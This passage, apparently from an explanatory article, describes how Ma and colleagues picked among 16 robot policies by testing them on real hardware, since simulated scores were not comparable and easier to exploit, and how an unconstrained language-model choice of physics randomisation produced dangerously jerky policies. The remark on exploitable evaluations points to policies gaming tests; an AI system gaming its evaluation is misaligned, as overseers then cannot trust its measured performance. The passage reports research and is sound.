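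Ma and colleagues made their final selection by testing the 16 policies on the real robot, because each had trained under different simulated physics and their scores weren't comparable. A hardware test is much harder to exploit, but the robot has to run the bad policies too. When the language model set the physics randomisation without suitable limits, 15 of 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that many immediately triggered the motors' power protection.
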